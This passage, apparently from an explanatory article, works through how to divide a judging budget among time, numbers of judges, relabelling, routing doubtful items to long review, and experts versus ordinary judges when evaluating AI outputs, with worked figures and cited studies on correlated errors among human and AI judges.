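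Splitting the time among more judges doesn't help either. If five judges had 96 seconds each, needed no reading time and made independent errors, each would be right 69.3% of the time and their majority vote would be right 82.7% of the time.

### What doubling the budget buys

This example uses the same curve and assumes that judges earn $30 an hour and that one judge assesses each of 1,000 items. The last column shows the cost of each doubling divided by the number of wrong verdicts it prevents.

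| Minutes per item | Total cost | Wrong verdicts | Cost per wrong verdict prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 362 | |
| 2 | $1,000 | 279 | $6 |
| 4 | $2,000 | 197 | $12 |
| 8 | $4,000 | 156 | $49 |
| 16 | $8,000 | 150 | $636 |

The first doubling of judging time prevents 84 wrong verdicts for $500, while the last prevents six for $4,000. The cost per error prevented rises so fast because a share $e^{-t/\tau}$ of the gap between chance and ceiling accuracy remains after time $t$, and doubling $t$ squares that share. It is 37% after two minutes, 14% after four and 2% after eight, so allowing more than eight minutes can add little accuracy.

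Accuracy may not rise fastest at the start. If judges need a minute to read, doubling the time from 30 seconds to one minute adds no accuracy, and doubling it again to two minutes adds 14 points.

The last $4,000 might raise accuracy more if it were spent on extra judges instead of more time for one judge. If their errors were independent, three judges with 5 minutes 20 seconds each would reach 91.9% by majority vote, above the 85% ceiling for a single judge. If all three could only guess on the same 30% of items, they would reach 84.8%, slightly less than one judge working for 16 minutes. Near the ceiling, the return on a larger budget therefore depends almost entirely on how often judges make the same mistakes.

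### How far judges' mistakes overlap

Statisticians describe the overlap with an effective number of votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. In the coin-flip example, $\phi$ is about 0.16, and three judges are worth 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included judging whether one sentence followed from another, and the ground truth was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/\phi$, or about 2.6. The panel was right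 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 AI judges supplied only about two effective votes on whether an answer was right or wrong. These results suggest that adding cheap AI votes to a human panel would stop helping after the first few.

People did better, with ten human labels per item worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes in Kohli's three datasets. This implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.17, so the coin-flip example is near the top of the range for real people on these tasks.

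But the human figure is probably too favourable. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool of answers, so the estimate captures only the overlap that arises because some items divide people more than others. The ground truth was also the majority answer of the same people, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

When workers lack the same knowledge, their most common answer can be wrong, and adding more workers like them only makes that answer look more certain. In *When majority voting fails*, Sun and Dance (2012) paid 30 online workers three cents each to translate a Chinese idiom, and repeated this for five idioms. The most common answer was wrong every time. For an idiom about attempting something beyond one's ability, 70% of workers gave the literal "Like a dog fails to draw a tiger". The marking was strict, however, and "Two birds with one stone"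 was rejected for an idiom that means achieving two things at once.

Judges who differ in skill are another reason for caution. By Sheng and colleagues' formula for unequal judges, the majority vote of three people who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 78.8% of the time, so the developer would do better to use only the best of them. But identifying the best judge usually takes a set of test items with trusted answers.

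### Judgments of a tenth of a second

For some tasks, the best way to divide a labelling budget is into many extremely short judgments. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed workers ten photographs per second and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a given object, such as a dog. People took about 0.4 seconds to react, and several more pictures went past in that time. Each worker saw the pictures in a different random order, so software could combine the late keypresses and work out which picture had prompted them.

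| Method | Total time per image | Flagged images that were right | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges at their own pace | 5.1 seconds | 97% | 96% |
| Five judges at 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 97% | 81% |
| Ten judges at 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 99% | 96% |

Ten hurried judges matched three careful ones in a fifth of the time. On short texts, two judges who saw each 105-word article for two seconds were nearly as precise at picking out a topic as three who took 14 seconds each, but they found fewer of the relevant articles (81% against 94%).

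People recognise a dog almost instantly and with almost no reading, so this task suits redundancy unusually well. When workers had to react to pictures with no dog in them, they found only 31% at the fastest speed. They found 90% at half a second per picture, but that reduced the speedup to a factor of two. Workers have to search the whole picture to confirm that it has no dog, just as a judge has to read an AI's whole answer to check for a missing step. Also, 72% of the hurried judges' misses were untypical examples of the target, and adding judges does little for items that everyone tends to miss.

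Krishna and colleagues accepted missing some targets in exchange for speed, because a developer collecting dog pictures can replace the missed ones by looking through more pictures. This does not work for a developer looking for dangerous outputs, where finding another one does not make up for the one missed.

### More items or more judges per item

Whether it is better to label new training examples or relabel old ones depends on how noisy the labels are and how many examples the developer already has. Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets, flipped some of the labels at random to imitate careless judges, and trained a simple classifier on the result. On a dataset about mushrooms, when labels were right 60% of the time and the classifier started with 100 examples, relabelling those examples improved it more than using the same number of labels on new ones. When labels were right 80% of the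 time and it started with 50 examples, labelling new examples improved it more.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly finds that labelling many examples once works better than labelling a few repeatedly, provided that examples are cheap and judges' accuracy is above some threshold. AI outputs usually meet the first condition, since a model can produce another answer at almost no cost.

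Sheng and colleagues also considered the case where a new example costs three times as much as a label. When labels were right 60% of the time, in 11 of the 12 datasets buying five labels per example was better than buying one, and in the other the two were about equal. They list as limitations that all these results assume errors are random and independent and every example is equally hard.

#### A model's average score

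For an average score, spreading the judges out is better still. If $N$ items each get $K$ judges, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{NK}$$

The first term reflects differences between items, and the second reflects differences between judges of the same item. With a fixed total of $NK$ verdicts, the second term cannot change, and the first is smallest when every verdict goes to a new item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains how to estimate such terms and then choose the number of items and raters for a target level of reliability. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that, in practice, one rating per document gave more stable results than two ratings for half as many.

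More items cannot remove a bias, though. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and judges are 75.8% accurate on both right and wrong outputs. They will approve about $0.7 \times 75.8\% + 0.3 \times 24.2\% = 60.3\%$ of the outputs. Going from 1,000 items to 10,000 would shrink the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5 and leave the score ten points too low. The developer can correct for this by having a small sample reviewed at length to measure the judges' accuracy $a$, and then calculating

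$$\text{true share right} = \frac{\text{share approved} - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

The best way to estimate an average score may therefore be to collect thousands of short judgments and a few dozen long ones. Each model needs its own set of long judgments, because training can change how easily judges miss its mistakes.

#### When opinions differ

The best number of judges per item changes if the developer cares about the spread of opinion, for example whether 55% or 95% of people find a comment offensive. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated this choice. The researchers fitted a simulator to the variation in people's answers in real datasets, then used it to generate human answers, answers from an ideal model that matched them, and answers from a slightly worse model. For each budget and number of responses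 per item, they checked whether a statistical test could detect that the second model was worse.

The table gives the smallest budget that worked, followed by the number of responses per item that gave the clearest result.

| Data | Comparing majority answers | Comparing the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
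| Offensive text | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1 per item) | 250 (40 per item) |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100 per item) | 250 (240 per item) |

For majority answers, one or two responses per item were usually best. The exception had 12 possible answers, so finding the most common one probably took many responses. For the spread of answers, the best designs used dozens or hundreds of responses per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting up to 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer at the same total cost. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), a summary for Google, Korn and Welty say that reliable results that reflect differences of opinion often need more than ten raters per item, while most researchers use one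 to five.

Copying the right-hand column would be risky because a thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because the worse model is a little worse on every item in the same random way. A real model may be excellent on most comments and terrible on sarcasm, and eight comments could easily include no sarcasm. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or check the results on newly collected data.

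The simulation also treated every response as coming from a new person. In practice, one person judges many items, and a harsh judge is harsh on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using the toxic comments, whose raters had worked through batches of 20. Comparing majority answers required 2,500 ratings when the analysis kept each rater's answers together, up from 500. Hiring 50 people to judge 20 items each is therefore safer than hiring five to judge 200 each, for about the same number of paid minutes.

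### Sending only doubtful items to long review

Most items in a typical batch need little time, so a developer can give everything a quick look and save the long reviews for doubtful cases. The simplest version keeps adding votes until one answer is far enough ahead. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) analyses a rule that stops at a lead of $\delta$ votes. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

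$$Q = \frac{p^{\delta}}{p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}}$$

If each judge is independently right 75% of the time and voting stops once one answer leads by three votes, the chosen answer is right 96.4% of the time, after an average of 5.6 votes. A panel of fixed size would need 11 votes per item to match that accuracy. When judges copy one another or share a bias, voting stops too soon, because their agreement is then weak evidence that the answer is right.

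When each vote on an item is as likely to be wrong as right, reaching a lead of three takes nine votes on average, and the winning answer is right half the time. A rule that keeps adding votes until one answer is clearly ahead therefore uses the most votes on the items where extra votes improve accuracy the least. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a capped version, which collects labels on an example until it reaches a confidence threshold or a maximum number of labels.

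How the developer measures doubt also matters. Sheng and colleagues first tried relabelling the examples whose labels disagreed most, but in the long run this did worse than relabelling every example in turn. When an example has 600 positive labels and 400 negative ones, the majority is almost certainly right if judges are better than chance, despite the heavy disagreement. Three matching labels may all be wrong, even though they show no disagreement. The researchers then estimated the probability that the current majority was wrong. With no starting assumption about the judges' accuracy, this probability is about 6% after three matching labels, 31% after two against one, and practically zero after 600 against 400.

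Relabelling by this estimate raised the trained classifiers' average accuracy from 73.7% to 76.4% when labels were right 60% of the time. Combining the estimate with the classifier's uncertainty about each example raised accuracy to 79.5% with the same number of labels. Confidence was much less useful in Rastogi's experiment with student grades, where the AI was often confident and wrong.

#### Who does the long review

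Routing helps only if the second review can settle items that the first could not. Suppose the budget is again eight minutes per item for 1,000 items, of which 300 are coin-flips, and one judge spends four minutes on each item. The judge gets 93.2% of the 700 ordinary items right and half of the coin-flips, or 803 in total. If the judge also knows exactly which 300 items were guesses, the remaining 4,000 minutes can go to those.

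| Use of the remaining 4,000 minutes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four more minutes on every item | 84.4% |
| 13 more minutes on each coin-flip, same judges | 80.3% |
| 4.4 minutes on each coin-flip, experts who cost three times as much | 89.3% |

The last row assumes that the experts get 80% of these items right. They would need to get about 64% right to beat the first row. Sending doubtful items back to the same sort of judge is worse than not routing them at all, because the judge would still be guessing after 13 more minutes.

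The gain also depends on which items the first judge flags. If the first judge flagged 300 items at random, accuracy would fall back to 84.4%, even if the experts judged every ordinary item among them correctly.

#### Rare serious errors

A majority vote can do worse than a single judge when each judge is likely to miss an error. If three independent judges each have a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, a majority notices it 22% of the time, but at least one judge notices it 66% of the time. So a single objection should be enough to trigger a long review.

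Checking every output that at least one judge objects to also means more false alarms. If three judges each wrongly object to 5% of sound outputs, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will object to 14% of sound outputs, or about 143 in every 1,000. Checking those at ten minutes each takes about 24 hours. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed flaw would do.

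The same contrast appeared with real people in Bulian's test using planted climate faults. A majority vote of the three raters caught hardly more faults than the average rater did alone, while acting on an objection from any one rater would have caught far more.

Items on which every judge agrees still need some checking. Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. The other 681 items included about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but no rule that selects items for review by disagreement could have picked out the remaining 29. A developer could at least estimate how common such mistakes are by checking a random sample of unanimous items.

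### More time or more expertise

Spending the budget on more time rather than on experts makes the most sense when the text contains everything the judge needs, as it did for QuALITY's untimed readers. Ordinary judges are also cheaper and easier to find, and paying extra for an expert can be a waste if the expert skims, as the lawyers who took two minutes per comparison may have done.

Expertise is worth more when judges lack knowledge they cannot learn within the time limit, as did the non-experts who tried *GPQA*'s science questions.

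Suppose an expert costs twice as much per minute as a non-expert, works at the same speed, and has an accuracy ceiling of 95% instead of 85%. The illustrative curve shows where one option overtakes the other.

| Budget, in ordinary judge's minutes | Ordinary judge | Expert with half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 84.4% | 88.9% |

Ordinary judges are better value at budgets below about five minutes, and experts are better value above that. This probably understates the advantage of experts, who also tend to be faster. An expert with a higher maximum accuracy who needed half as long to reach the same share of it would be better value at every budget in the table.

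Tools can be cheaper than either. They can reduce the time judges spend searching, as selected quotations did for readers of long stories, or raise the accuracy judges can reach, as a proof checker does. GPT-4's critiques helped raters find more of the planted climate faults. Evans and colleagues tried to get more from a few slow judgments by training a model to predict the rest. But a tool can pass its mistakes on to every judge who uses it, which makes the judges' errors overlap more and reduces the value of a second opinion.

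Asking workers to compare answers instead of producing them can also help. Sun and Dance showed workers pairs of candidate translations for one of the idioms and asked which was better. The correct translation won within five rounds, although most workers had been unable to produce it. The method was unreliable on three puzzles. Across all 12 sets of comparisons, three of them for the idiom, workers favoured the right answer in only five.

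A small pilot can show a developer which kind of task it has. The developer could take 200 items with trusted answers and have one group of ordinary judges spend five minutes on each, a second group spend ten, and a group of experts spend five. If the ordinary judges are clearly more accurate with ten minutes than with five, more time is still worth buying. If only the experts do better, the ordinary judges are probably close to the highest accuracy they can reach. With 200 items, a ten-point gap should usually be detectable, but a gap of two or three points could easily be noise.
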